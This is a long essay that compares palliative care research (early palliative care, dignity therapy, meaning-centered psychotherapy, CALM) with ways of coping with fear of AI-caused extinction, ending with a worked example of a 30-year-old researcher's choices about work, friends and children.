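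People who fear AI can presumably look after their distress without giving up on prevention. They may even do better not to wait, since people who think of comfort as surrender have a reason to put it off, as many hospice patients do. Such care need not take much time, as Temel's patients averaged four visits in the first 12 weeks. But the trials give little reason to expect it to relieve anxiety, which many people worried about AI complain of. The comparison also fits donations less well, because a donor can't give the same dollar to a malaria charity and an AI policy group, whereas a patient can see both an oncologist and a palliative care nurse.

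### Patients who expected to live

Treatment and comfort conflict when a treatment makes a patient's last weeks worse and has almost no chance of helping. In *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences*, Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998) studied how patients come to choose such treatment. They asked 917 hospital patients with advanced lung or colon cancer how likely they were to live another six months, and whether they preferred treatment to extend life or care to relieve pain and discomfort. They also asked the patients' doctors for a forecast.

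According to an editorial published with the study and quoted by CancerNetwork, 82% of the patients overestimated their survival, while the doctors were reasonably accurate. Patients who believed they would live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life-extending treatment, compared with those who saw at least a 10% chance of dying sooner. Patients who preferred such treatment were more likely to undergo aggressive treatment, such as attempted resuscitation. They were no more likely to be alive six months later, once the researchers had allowed for how ill they were at the start.

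Weeks and colleagues observed patients rather than assigning them to treatments, so the study can't show that false hope caused the choices. Someone already determined to fight may talk themselves into optimism. A second analysis of Temel's trial is better evidence that patients can safely stop chemotherapy earlier, because the trial randomly assigned patients to early palliative care. According to *Integration of Specialized Palliative Care with Oncological Treatment*, 62% of all the patients had chemotherapy in their last two months. Those with early palliative care had half the odds of receiving it intravenously in that period, and they did not die sooner.

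Weeks's optimists wanted more treatment because they thought it would save them, but people who think AI will probably turn out well often see less need for intervention. The closest match to Weeks's patients is a person who agrees that superintelligence would be lethal by default but overrates their own plan for making it safe. Yudkowsky was warning about such people when he objected to convenient assumptions.

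The treatments considered hopeless also change over time. Newer drugs keep some people with advanced lung cancer alive for years, and people with AIDS helped bring about an even larger improvement in their own prognosis. Doctors in 1998 were still right to stop treatments that didn't work, but it would have been a mistake for researchers to stop looking for effective ones.

### What futile treatment would mean for AI

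In 1990 the physician Lawrence Schneiderman and two colleagues proposed that doctors should call a treatment futile if it had been useless in the last 100 cases. But 100 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. That chance of a few more weeks may not be worth the suffering to a dying patient, but humanity's survival would be worth a great deal of effort even at those odds. The test also can't be applied to superintelligence, because there are no past cases to count.

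Chemotherapy near the end of life harms the patient by causing nausea, exhaustion and days in the hospital. Most AI safety research doesn't make the world's remaining years worse in this way. If a researcher spends five years on a method that fails, the main losses are the researcher's time and someone's money.

Some safety work does have harmful side effects. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. The method made AI systems better behaved, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, which drew more money into the race to build stronger systems. A safety test that misses the real danger can reassure a company that ought to stop. The drastic schemes that Yudkowsky warned against could do much more harm. A long halt to AI development would also hurt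 people with diseases that AI might have helped to cure. People should drop a project if harms like these outweigh its chance of helping, but that is a reason to choose a better project rather than hospice.

Work that only buys time isn't futile either. Dialysis doesn't cure kidney failure, but patients who depend on it usually die within a couple of weeks of stopping. This is probably one reason only 31% of Medicare patients who died with end-stage kidney disease had enrolled in hospice, compared with 53% of all Medicare patients who died (MedPAC, 2026). If an international agreement held back superintelligence for a year at a time, people would have good reason to keep renewing it even if nobody ever solved alignment.

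The medical lesson about late treatment applies better to individuals. A researcher might work every weekend on a project they privately consider hopeless, and hardly see their children as a result. They may be wrong about the project, but if they are right, they have as much reason to stop as a patient on a fourth round of chemotherapy.

### Who could agree to stop

An adult who understands the consequences can refuse any treatment, including one that would probably work. When a patient can't speak, relatives and doctors try to choose what the patient would have wanted. Relatives often disagree, and the LessWrong commenter expected similar disagreement over civilizational hospice, because many people would still be trying to prevent the catastrophes.

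Humanity has left no instructions about when to give up, and nobody can decide for it as a next of kin would for a patient. Most Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about human survival, but they didn't say they wanted anyone to stop protecting it. Young children can't be asked. A hospice patient gives up only their own chance to live, but even if most adults agreed to give up, they would also be deciding for a minority who wanted to live.

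The companies trying to build superintelligence haven't asked for everyone's consent either, and a government that stopped them would overrule people who want the technology. But unlike extinction, a ban could later be reversed by voters.

People don't need anyone's permission to stop working on AI risk themselves. A researcher can leave the field to spend more time with family, and a donor can fund malaria nets instead, without deciding anything for the rest of humanity. As long as others keep the work going, the researcher and donor can also come back to it, as hospice patients sometimes go back to chemotherapy.

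## Dignity therapy and the question of who inherits

Patients may want to leave something to the people who will outlive them, whether they enter hospice or continue chemotherapy. Harvey Chochinov, a psychiatrist at the University of Manitoba, developed dignity therapy, a short psychotherapy, around this wish. It produces a legacy document, an edited record of the patient's memories, values and messages, which the patient gives to people they choose. People who expect an AI catastrophe might want to use it too, but it depends more than most palliative care on someone surviving to receive the document.

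### Chochinov's model and the interview

Yudkowsky defined dignity by humanity's odds of survival, whereas Chochinov began by asking dying people what the word meant to them. In 2002 he and his colleagues published a model of what protects or wears down a patient's sense of dignity, based on interviews with 50 patients who had advanced cancer.

Terao and Satoh list seven themes that the therapy draws from this model. "Generativity" is the wish to guide the next generation and leave something lasting. "Continuity of self" is the feeling of still being the same person despite the illness. Patients also want to keep some of their roles, such as parent or colleague, and to keep their pride and their hope. "Aftermath concerns" are worries about how others will manage after the patient dies, and "care tenor" is how other people treat the patient.

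*Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (2013), a reprint of a 2011 paper by Chochinov and colleagues, describes the procedure. A therapist first spends about half an hour explaining the idea and showing the patient a list of questions. Some are about the patient's life, such as "When did you feel most alive?" Others are about the patient's hopes for their loved ones, lessons they would like to pass on, and any instructions that might help the family prepare for the future. Another is about whether anything still needs to be said.

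A few days later the therapist records a conversation of about an hour. Someone transcribes and edits it into a readable narrative, and within about four working days the therapist reads the whole document aloud to the patient, who can correct it. Montross-Thomas, Irwin and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing legacy in palliative care*, think the reading is valuable in itself because it shows patients that someone has witnessed their history. The patient then decides who should have the document.

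The editing matters because people talking freely may say things that would hurt a relative, but it takes time. *Care of the human spirit and the role of dignity therapy* (Fitchett, Emanuel and colleagues, 2015) describes an American hospice where therapists spent about six hours on each patient and the documents averaged eight single-spaced pages. In British care homes the work took about 15 hours per resident, partly because residents kept remembering things they wanted to add.

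### What the trials found

*Dignity Therapy* (Chochinov, Hack and colleagues, 2005) describes the first test of the therapy, on 100 terminally ill patients in Canada and Australia. Afterwards the patients reported slightly less suffering and depression. Fitchett and colleagues note that 91% were satisfied, 76% said the therapy had heightened their sense of dignity, and 81% said it had helped or would help their family. Patients who thought it helped their family also tended to find life more meaningful (correlation 0.48). Of the relatives whom researchers later questioned, 78% said the document produced in the therapy had comforted them in their grief.

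This study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from good palliative care or from an hour of a kind person's attention. The 2011 trial controlled for both. Between 2005 and 2008, researchers in Winnipeg, Perth and New York randomly assigned 441 patients, all expected to live six months or less, to one of three groups. One group received dignity therapy. Another received "client-centered care", which involved the same number of meetings but focused on the patient's illness and symptoms and produced no document. The third received only standard palliative care, which was also available to the other two groups.

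About a third of the patients assigned to dignity therapy died, became too ill or otherwise dropped out, compared with about a fifth in each of the other groups. That left 326 patients to analyze. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measures, which covered depression, anxiety, hopelessness, desire for death and other kinds of distress.

Patients also completed a survey at the end, and dignity therapy did better on it. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

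| What the patient's study group had done | Dignity therapy | Client-centered care | Standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Been helpful to me | 4.23 | 3.72 | 3.50 |
| Helped my family, or will help them | 3.93 | 3.29 | 3.20 |
| Changed how my family sees me, or could | 3.58 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Increased my sense of dignity | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.09 |
| Lessened my sadness and depression | 3.11 | 2.65 | 2.57 |
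| Increased my will to live | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.76 |
| Lessened my sense of suffering | 2.86 | 2.77 | 2.70 |

Dignity therapy was significantly better than both alternatives in the first four rows. For sadness, it was significantly better than standard care but not the other alternative. The groups hardly differed in the last two rows.

Later trials were also mixed. A British trial of 45 patients with advanced cancer found no effect on distress about dignity, though patients were more hopeful a week later. A Portuguese trial of 60 terminally ill patients found less depression and anxiety. *Dignity Therapy Helps Terminally Ill Patients Maintain a Sense of Peace* (Iani, De Vincenzo and colleagues, 2020) reports that benefit from the early results of an Italian trial. A trial of 70 patients compared dignity therapy with a waiting list and with life review, in which patients also look back over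 their lives but usually leave no document. Terao and Satoh report that dignity therapy did more than either for generativity and for "ego-integrity", the sense that one's life forms an acceptable whole. This is some evidence that having something to hand on matters.

The largest trial since 2011 took place at six American cancer clinics, which began with usual palliative care and then added dignity therapy, two clinics at a time, in random order. Wilkie, Fitchett and colleagues (2024), in *Engaging Mortality*, analyzed 579 patients using a scale of "dignity impact" that runs from 7 to 35. Patients who had dignity therapy started lower than the others, at 24.3 compared with 25.9, and ended level with them at about 26. After adjusting for starting scores and differences between clinics, the researchers attributed a modest gain of 1.8 points to the therapy. They found no significant change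 in how prepared patients felt for death or how complete they felt their lives were.

In *Use of dignity therapy in palliative care*, Velasco Yanez, Corpes and colleagues (2025) collected 82 articles and other documents published since 2016. They found signs of benefit for patients and families, including children and people in the early stages of an illness. But this was a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without combining the results into one estimate, and the limitation that the studies reported most often was a small number of participants. The therapy is clearly popular with patients who complete it, though it is still uncertain whether it relieves distress.

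### Why patients value it anyway

One explanation is that most patients in the 2011 trial had little distress to relieve. On a list of 25 problems, scored from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (overwhelming), they gave "feeling life no longer has meaning or purpose" an average of about 1.6 before treatment. Their will to live averaged about 9 out of 10. Very distressed patients may be less likely to volunteer for such studies or finish them.

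A trial reported in *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing* therefore admitted only patients with raised anxiety and depression. Among its 68 patients, distress stayed about the same with dignity therapy and rose without it. Patients who had dignity therapy also rated their quality of life higher afterwards. These results fit the explanation, but the trial was small, and the therapy seems to have prevented a rise in distress rather than reduced it.

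Researchers may also have measured the wrong things or measured them too soon. Montross-Thomas and colleagues found that hospice staff seldom described dignity therapy as a remedy for distress and talked more about contentment, gratitude and unfinished business. The researchers therefore designed a trial to measure mainly positive feelings and a sense of closure. Patients may also need time to think about the document or share it, but with a longer follow-up, more of them die before they can be assessed.

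Another possible explanation is that patients were being polite. They knew which treatment they had received, and a therapist had just given them a carefully made record of their lives. The client-centered group received equal attention but no such record. Wilkie's dignity scale has the same weakness, since it also asks patients how much they agree with a set of statements.

Politeness probably accounts for some of the high ratings, but it doesn't explain why patients were so selective. On average, they agreed that the therapy had helped them and that it had helped or would help their family, but they did not agree that it had lessened their suffering or increased their will to live. The survey and the distress scales conflict less than they seem to, because patients felt much as they had before and were still glad to have done the therapy. Similarly, a parent may feel no happier after signing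 a will but still have good reason to want it signed.

### Scheffler's asteroid

A will is useful only if somebody is left to inherit. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures given at Berkeley that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler examines how much else depends on other people outliving us. He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living, since he doesn't believe that anyone survives their own death.

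He thinks few people would be indifferent to the asteroid just because they won't be there to see it. He takes this as evidence that people care about more than their own experiences. They also want the people and things they value to last, which he calls a conservative side to valuing. He argues that wills and bequests matter to people largely because they seem to offer a way to keep caring for what they value after they die, a hope the asteroid would end.

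Scheffler then asks which activities would still seem worth doing. He thinks projects are especially vulnerable if they may not succeed for a long time or if their value lies in helping many people over a long period. The search for a cure for cancer meets both conditions. Even if researchers found a cure tomorrow, patients would benefit from it only briefly. Much scientific research, political activism and construction is vulnerable for the same reasons.

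The asteroid also kills the reader's friends and children, which would be horrifying on its own. Scheffler avoids this complication in a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman quotes Scheffler's forecast of "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair". Scheffler suggests that even food, sex, music and the enjoyment of nature might lose much of their appeal. *After the Meteor Strike*, in the London Review of Books, describes the predicted result as a general draining of meaning from people's lives.

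Everyone alive in the infertility scenario dies at about the time they would have died anyway, so any despair they feel must be over strangers who will never exist. Scheffler concludes that many other things matter to us only if we are confident that other people will survive. In a passage quoted by NYU Law (2012), he says that without this frame of reference our sense of importance "is destabilized and begins to erode".

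Scheffler concedes that these are unverifiable guesses about how people would react. People who expect AI to cause extinction provide a rough check, and their reactions vary a great deal. The reader of Ozy Brennan's article who had a backlog of results to write up did find the work a bit pointless. But several of Brennan's interviewees still enjoyed good food, escape rooms and their children. Since most of them thought humanity had some chance of surviving, this is only weak evidence against Scheffler.

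### What keeps its value

Timmerman accepts that people might react as Scheffler predicts, but asks whether they should. He imagines an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. While carving it, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still enjoy the sculpture in the same way, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to consider it less worthwhile.

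He separates future-oriented projects, such as cancer research, from present-oriented ones, which are meant to affect people who already exist. He argues that most people spend most of their time on present-oriented projects. Those who don't could switch to present-oriented projects that are about as meaningful, and their lives need not go worse overall. They could still reasonably lament the end of humanity, because the world would contain less good than they had believed.

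Timmerman's ice sculpture example makes his argument look easier than it is, because the sculpture was never meant to last. He also considers a playwright who learns that soon after her death nobody will ever again read or perform a play. Scheffler would say she has lost part of what she was doing, because she saw herself as carrying on a tradition, and this seems right. But she hasn't lost all of it, since her plays can still move an audience next month. Even the cancer researcher may keep something. Timmerman, citing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, leaves open the possibility that difficult and ingenious work has some value even if nobody benefits.

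Another reply comes from Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Nazi concentration camps. He held that what a person has done, loved and suffered is safe once it has happened, because nothing can undo it. On this view, extinction can't change the fact that a good marriage took place, even if no one is left to remember it. This answers the fear that the end of humanity would cancel everything before it. But it also makes cruelty and waste as permanent as love, and it gives less help to someone with an unfinished project, because only what has already happened is safe.

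Both scenarios spare the reader an early death, which most people who fear AI do not expect to escape. They also differ from an AI catastrophe in that nobody can do anything about the asteroid or the infertility. Research on AI alignment is as future-oriented as research on cancer, but the threat of extinction makes alignment research more worthwhile, provided that it has some chance of working.

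### A legacy document when everyone may die

No one appears to have tested dignity therapy on people who expect a catastrophe to kill everyone, so what follows is inferred from the model and from what patients say. It assumes the worst case, in which nobody outlives the person by more than a few days.

| Theme in Chochinov's model | What remains |
|---|---|
| Continuity of self | All of it |
| Keeping one's roles | All of it, for as long as there is time |
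| Pride | Pride in what one has already done |
| Hope | Hopes for the coming months or years |
| Generativity | Teaching and helping people now, but no influence on later generations |
| Aftermath concerns | Nothing to arrange, because nobody will have to manage afterwards |
| Care tenor | All of it, since it depends on people who are present |

Dignity therapy would keep more of its value without future generations than Scheffler's argument might suggest, because the readers of a legacy document are usually people the patient already knows. A husband can read it the evening it is finished. An apology to a sister is a present-oriented project in Timmerman's sense, and it achieves its purpose when she hears it. A patient can also settle a quarrel or thank an old teacher without a document.

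The interview also helps the person who speaks. A 56-year-old woman in the 2011 trial said that the therapy had shown her "I am not the cancer, I am still in here." Someone who has thought about little except AI for a year might be glad of a similar reminder. Fitchett and colleagues review a study of 50 edited transcripts in which patients kept returning to two or three core values, such as family, pleasure, caring and a sense of accomplishment, and used the conversation to confirm who they were. A study of 12 Canadian patients sorted their interviews into three types: those mainly about life before the illness, those about the change in the patient's health and what it meant, and those about the future without the patient, which is the only type that needs survivors.

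Extinction would leave no bereaved relatives to read the document. This is a serious loss, because patients in the 2011 trial agreed more strongly that the therapy would help their families than that it had given them dignity or purpose. In the 2005 study, patients who thought they had helped their families also tended to find life more meaningful. This correlation doesn't show which came first, but it suggests that people who write only for posterity would get much less from the exercise if they stopped believing there would be one.

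The questions about the future are also harder to answer. A dying mother can tell her eight-year-old what she hopes for him because she expects him to grow up. A mother who thinks that AI will kill them both has to decide whether to write as if he will grow up. She can do so honestly, since she can hope for things she doesn't expect, but she may find it more painful than comforting. Unlike a patient's child, her son is in as much danger as she is, and she might do better to ask him what he would like to do this summer.

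Few people are certain enough of extinction to assume that nobody will inherit what they leave. Someone who puts the chance at 25% thinks humanity is three times as likely to survive as to die out. They may also die of an ordinary cause first and leave a family behind. A legacy document takes a few hours to make, so it is worth making even if there is a substantial chance that nobody will be left to keep it.

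Dignity therapy may also suit people who are not yet close to death. Palachi, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of early dignity therapy on quality of life*, offered it to 39 people with incurable brain tumors. Patients who expected to live more than a year benefited most. A week after the therapy, their anxiety about death had fallen by about 6.5 points on a 75-point scale. The study was small and had no control group, and the patients' anxiety scores had begun to rise again four weeks later, though not significantly.

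### Writing for AI systems or other minds

Someone who can't count on human readers might look for others. In 1977 NASA attached a gold-plated record of greetings, music and pictures to each of its two Voyager spacecraft, in case extraterrestrials found them. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that a writer's best chance of intellectual immortality was probably to write for AI systems, which learn from enormous amounts of text. A person who expected AI to outlast humanity could take the same advice, though Cowen was not writing about extinction. By contrast, a project on the list compiled by Velasco Yanez and colleagues uses AI only as a tool, to help seriously ill patients create a legacy for other people to read.

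A record of this kind would keep something from being forgotten, as a legacy document does, but it is unlikely to serve a legacy document's other purposes. Patients give their documents to people who love them, miss them and may act on their advice. A superintelligence with goals of its own might store every letter ever written without caring about any of them. Storage is also not enough for the conservative side of valuing that Scheffler describes, because people who love chess or choral singing want others to go on playing and singing.

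If an AI system or an alien species could come to value such things for itself, part of a human tradition would continue. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can value anything, and MIRI's argument for doom includes the premise that a superintelligence would want something quite different from what people want. Writing to one takes only an afternoon, though, so a person who finds comfort in it loses little even if the superintelligence never values what they wrote.

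## Therapies for meaning and for living in two minds about death

A legacy document records what has mattered in a patient's life, but some patients no longer feel that anything matters. William Breitbart, a psychiatrist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, developed a therapy for them. In Toronto, Gary Rodin and colleagues developed another for patients who probably have at least a year to live and so have to plan for both living and dying. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely but not certain have a similar problem.

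### Meaning-centered psychotherapy

In *Potential Power of Meaning-Centered Group Psychotherapy in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Breitbart traces his therapy to studies of dying patients. Those with low spiritual well-being, which covers both religious faith and a sense of meaning, were more likely to feel hopeless, think about suicide or want to hasten their death. This was true even after his team controlled for depression, and despair was linked much more strongly to a loss of meaning than to a lack of faith. Breitbart wanted to offer these patients something besides antidepressants, and he found it in the work of Viktor Frankl.

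Frankl held that the wish for meaning is a basic human drive and that life can have meaning up to its last moment. He thought people find meaning mainly in what they create, what they experience and the attitude they take to suffering. He did not write specifically for cancer patients, but Breitbart adapted his ideas for them in eight weekly group sessions that put more emphasis on history (the past a person inherits and the legacy they leave). *Meaning-centered psychotherapy for Chinese caregivers of patients with advanced cancer* explains that people cannot choose their past but can choose which parts of it to repeat and which to avoid passing on.

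| Source of meaning | Where it comes from | Example exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The past a person was given, the life they are making and what they will hand on | Draw a lifeline and look at which goals they reached |
| Attitudinal | How a person chooses to face limits they can't remove | Describe past losses and how they faced them, and say what a good death would be |
| Creative | Work, causes, responsibilities and acts of courage | Discuss whom they are responsible for and when they have shown courage |
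| Experiential | Love, nature, art and humor | Name ways in which love, beauty and humor connect them to life |

*Spanish Adaptation of Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy for Participants With Cancer* (Marco, Llombart and colleagues, 2022) lists the therapy's sessions. In the first, patients recall moments that felt meaningful, and for homework they read Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning*. In the second, they answer "Who am I?" as they were before cancer and as they are now. The third session covers the past, and the fourth the present and future. The fifth covers attitudes to life's limits and introduces a "legacy project", which patients work on at home. The sixth and seventh cover creativity and experience. In the last, patients present their projects, talk about their hopes for the future and say goodbye.

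The fifth session is the hardest to get right. In *Acceptance of Caregiver–Patient Support to Latinx Coping with Advanced Cancer (CASA) Intervention*, researchers showed a caregiver a similar exercise. He liked it but warned that questions about death might make patients feel they had already left the world. He preferred to ask patients how their families would remember them.

### Whether it works

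Breitbart's team tested the group version and a seven-session individual version, each in a pilot and then in a larger trial. Other researchers adapted the group version for cancer survivors, and *Efficacy of meaning-centered group psychotherapy for cancer survivors* (2017) gives their results.

| Version | Patients | Compared with | Advantage of meaning-centered therapy | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
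| Group, pilot | 90 | Supportive group | Spiritual well-being | Stronger two months later |
| Group, larger trial | 253 | Supportive group | Quality of life, depression, hopelessness | Most of the improvement remained after two months |
| Individual, pilot | 120 | Massage | Spiritual well-being, quality of life | Gone two months later |
| Individual, larger trial | 321 | Supportive therapy and usual care | Small gains, mostly over usual care | Researchers followed patients for 16 weeks after treatment |
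| Group, cancer survivors | 170 | Supportive group and usual care | Meaning and purpose, mostly over usual care | Less distress and depression than usual care at six months |

In the larger group trial, 32% of the patients never came to a session, usually because the times didn't suit them or their health had worsened. Only 40% completed the questionnaires two months after treatment. Depression fell by 0.67 standard deviations in the meaning-centered groups and by 0.34 in the supportive groups, where patients shared their troubles and advised one another. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the two treatments. The meaning-centered groups' advantage in spiritual well-being, which the therapy was meant to improve, was no longer significant when the researchers counted everyone and made no statistical adjustments.

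The starting scores are also a problem. Patients in the meaning-centered groups began with an average depression score of 16.4, compared with 12.8 in the supportive groups. Two months after treatment, the averages were 11.5 and 9.8. The supportive groups scored slightly better on all seven measures at that point, so the case for meaning-centered therapy rests on its patients having improved more from a worse start. People who score unusually badly once tend to score better the next time regardless of treatment, which probably explains part of the improvement. The patients also filled in the first questionnaires after learning which therapy they would get, which could have affected their answers.

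The larger trial of the individual version, *Individual meaning-centered psychotherapy for the treatment of psychological and existential distress* (2018), found more modest benefits. The therapy did better than usual care on five of seven measures, including anxiety, by between 0.1 and 0.34 standard deviations. It did better than supportive therapy only on quality of life and sense of meaning, by 0.19. Meaning-centered therapy probably helps a little, but any attentive therapist would probably provide some of that help.

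The survivors' trial may be more relevant to people worried about AI, because survivors can feel well and live for decades while knowing that the cancer might return. Right after the therapy, participants' sense of personal meaning was 0.81 standard deviations higher than with usual care. But they did significantly better than survivors in a supportive group only on personal growth and on feeling able to manage their surroundings.

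### CALM and double awareness

Rodin's therapy is called Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully, or CALM. Most patients have three to six sessions of up to an hour, spread over three to six months, and can bring their caregiver. *Testing the Treatment Integrity of the Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully* describes four domains: controlling symptoms and dealing with doctors; how illness has changed the patient's sense of self and close relationships; what gives the patient's life meaning; and how to face the future, including hope and the process of dying. Therapists spend more time on whichever domain the patient needs most.

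CALM aims at "double awareness", defined in *"Double awareness" in psychotherapy for patients living with advanced cancer* as the capacity to be engaged in the world while preparing for impending death. Rodin and his colleague Camilla Zimmermann coined the term in 2008, according to *Measuring double awareness in patients with advanced cancer*. A patient with double awareness might book a holiday and write a will in the same week. The ASCO Post's *Navigating Difficult Waters* compares this to walking a tightrope, since a patient can know death is coming and still have a strong will to live.

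Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, randomly assigned 305 patients with advanced cancer to CALM plus usual care or to usual care alone. Patients who received CALM were less depressed, by 0.23 standard deviations after three months and 0.29 after six. The six-month difference was 1.3 points on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, less than the five-point change that doctors usually count as important to a patient. Some patients benefited more than this average. Among those who had been at least moderately troubled by depression, patients who received CALM had about three times the odds of improving by five points. After six months, CALM patients were also better prepared for the end of life, which included putting their finances in order and preparing their families.

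About a quarter of the patients had dropped out by six months, most because they had died. Everyone knew who was getting the therapy, and the other group received no extra attention, so any benefit may have come from regular conversations with a kind professional rather than from CALM's particular methods. CALM also didn't improve spiritual well-being overall, as Terao and Satoh point out. A later review, *Effectiveness of Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully Therapy on Health‐Related Outcomes*, combined six studies and found a much larger effect on depression, 0.65 standard deviations, but their results varied so widely that the average is hard to interpret.

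CALM reduced distress about death only in patients who started with a moderate amount of it. Rodin and colleagues suggest that the least distressed may already have been coping, or not thinking about death, and that the most distressed may have felt too overwhelmed to talk about it. If people frightened of AI are similar, someone too afraid to sleep may need help with the fear before talking about death helps.

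### Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst

Doctors had a simpler version of this idea before Rodin and Zimmermann named it. *Hope for the Best, and Prepare for the Worst* (Back, Arnold and Quill, 2003) advises doctors to discuss both outcomes with seriously ill patients, starting early in the illness and returning to the subject regularly.

Their example is Mr. J., a 40-year-old father of two whose lung cancer has spread despite two kinds of chemotherapy. He begs his doctor not to give up on him. She knows more chemotherapy will probably fail, and is tempted to offer an experimental treatment and say no more. Instead she tells him that she is hoping for the best and will do all she can, but that they should also prepare in case the treatment doesn't work. She asks what he is hoping for, and then whether he wants to talk about what happens if things go badly. He says it sounds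 as if she is giving up. She answers that she has this conversation with all her seriously ill patients, and that it helps her look after them whatever happens. He still doesn't want to think about it, so she asks what makes it hard. He admits he is afraid his wife won't cope, and they can now start planning for her.

The rule also helps patients who only prepare for the worst. Back and colleagues describe a 65-year-old woman with breast cancer in her bones who is so afraid of dying in pain that she is stockpiling painkillers. Her doctor can promise good pain control and then invite her to hope that the drug tamoxifen will hold back the cancer for many months, and that she will be there for her first grandchild's birth in three months. People preoccupied with AI catastrophe are probably more like her than like Mr. J., and may need reminding of what could go well.

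Back and colleagues based their advice on clinical experience and descriptive studies. They acknowledged that no study had tested whether supporting hope and preparation together improves the quality of patients' lives or deaths.

### The four sources of meaning if AI may end the world

None of these trials, nor any of the 19 that Terao and Satoh reviewed, tested a therapy on people distressed about AI. Terao and Satoh do list climate change and the digital revolution among the causes of rising existential anxiety. CALM's developers write in *Psychotherapeutic Approach for Advanced Illness* that they are adapting it to other life-threatening illnesses, but fear of AI isn't an illness, so applying these findings to it is an inference.

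Experience depends least on the future, since a person can enjoy a joke or a walk by the sea without knowing whether the world will last another decade. But expecting a loss can spoil the enjoyment. Parv Mahajan, the student who cried at the sight of a leaf, was upset because he still found the world beautiful. Love also concerns the future, because people want those they love to go on living.

A person can choose their attitude whatever the future holds, but Frankl had unavoidable suffering in mind. He thought that when people can remove the cause of their suffering, doing so is the meaningful response. Someone who faces AI catastrophe with composure but does nothing about it, although they could, has misread him. People who fear mainly for their children might find more use in the version of the therapy for relatives. *Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy for Cancer Caregivers* includes a session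 on how caregivers choose to face the possible death of the person they look after.

Creative meaning comes partly from what Timmerman calls present-oriented projects, such as cooking for friends, and partly from future-oriented ones, which are more at risk. But commitment and courage don't depend on success, so a person can find meaning in having tried.

One part of the historical source of meaning, the legacy meant for later generations, depends on there being a future, as a legacy document does. The other parts, the past a person came from and the life they have already made, are secure.

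### A researcher of 30

Suppose a medical researcher aged 30 thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If the danger is the same every year, that is about 5% a year. Ignoring other causes of death, by her estimate she has a 77% chance of reaching 35 and a 60% chance of reaching 40. On average, she would live through nearly eight of the next ten years. She has to make decisions about work, friends and children.

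*Double awareness* (Burgers, van den Bent and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 46 Dutch patients aged 23 to 44 who expected cancer to shorten their lives. One of them, a man with a slow-growing brain tumor, described a useful method for making decisions. He first asks himself what he would have decided without the tumor, and then what he will decide with it. He tries not to hold back from anything he would have done when healthy.

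If it weren't for AI, the researcher would start a 15-year study. With AI, that study has at most a 60% chance of benefiting anyone, compared with 90% for a two-year project. The long study is therefore the better choice only if its benefit would be at least one and a half times as large, which it may well be. She could also move into work on preventing the catastrophe. Lowering the risk by only one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, though she can't know whether her work would achieve even that. Whichever she chooses, she has reason under both outlooks not to work every weekend, because she will want to be healthy at 40 if the world survives and won't want to have spent her last years at a desk if it doesn't.

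The decision about friendship is the easiest of the three, because seeing more of her friends is good in either case. She might tell one or two of them what she fears and talk about other things on most other evenings. She may especially enjoy the company of a friend who thinks the risk is 1%.

Her two outlooks conflict over children. If she has a baby a year from now, the child has about a 37% chance of dying before age nine. If she waits ten years to see what happens, she has a 60% chance of being alive at 40, when she may find it hard to conceive. Probabilities can't settle this, because it depends partly on whether she thinks a short, happy childhood is better than none, and thoughtful people disagree about that. A therapist could help her and her partner find out what each of them wants. They could also agree to decide by a fixed date, perhaps when she is 33, and consider freezing embryos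 in the meantime. They would then be less likely to put off the decision until they no longer have a choice.

### Two outlooks or acceptance

Breitbart's most ambitious goal is for dying patients to accept the life they have lived and, through that, to accept death. Someone with weeks to live is right to expect death. The researcher can accept that she might die, but if she accepts that she will, she is treating a 40% chance as a certainty. She might then give up her savings, her career and the chance of a child, and have a 60% chance of regretting it at age 40. She would also lose her reason to work on prevention.

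Double awareness suits her better, and in one way it should come more easily to her than to the patients it was designed for. Two-thirds of the people in the CALM trial had died within a year of its end. They had to stay interested in life while knowing they would almost certainly die soon. The researcher has a real chance of a long life, so her estimate makes it reasonable both to hope for one and to prepare for a short one. The fit would be worse if she put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, which would leave her close to a dying patient's position, or at 1%, which would give her little to prepare for.

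The main objection is that living this way is tiring. Patients who discussed Burgers and colleagues' early results in focus groups called life exhausting because they were always looking for some kind of balance, and only one of them had found it. Back and colleagues also warn that some patients may not want to live with the strain. The strain could be worse with AI, because a patient's attention shifts partly with hospital appointments and scan results, while news about AI arrives every day. The researcher could review her estimate on two set dates a year and ignore most of the news in between. One of the Dutch patients did something similar with his plans for euthanasia. He made them with his family doctor earlier than his specialist thought necessary, then thought of them as a plan on a bookshelf that he could take down when he needed it.

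The term "double awareness" can also make avoidance sound respectable. About half of the Dutch patients said they suppressed thoughts about cancer and dying, and some believed that talking about death would bring it on. Burgers and colleagues don't regard this as denial, because not thinking about a prognosis can protect hope. They interviewed each patient only once, so they couldn't tell whether those who suppressed these thoughts were better or worse off later. The CALM trial didn't measure double awareness, so it can't show whether that is why the therapy helps.

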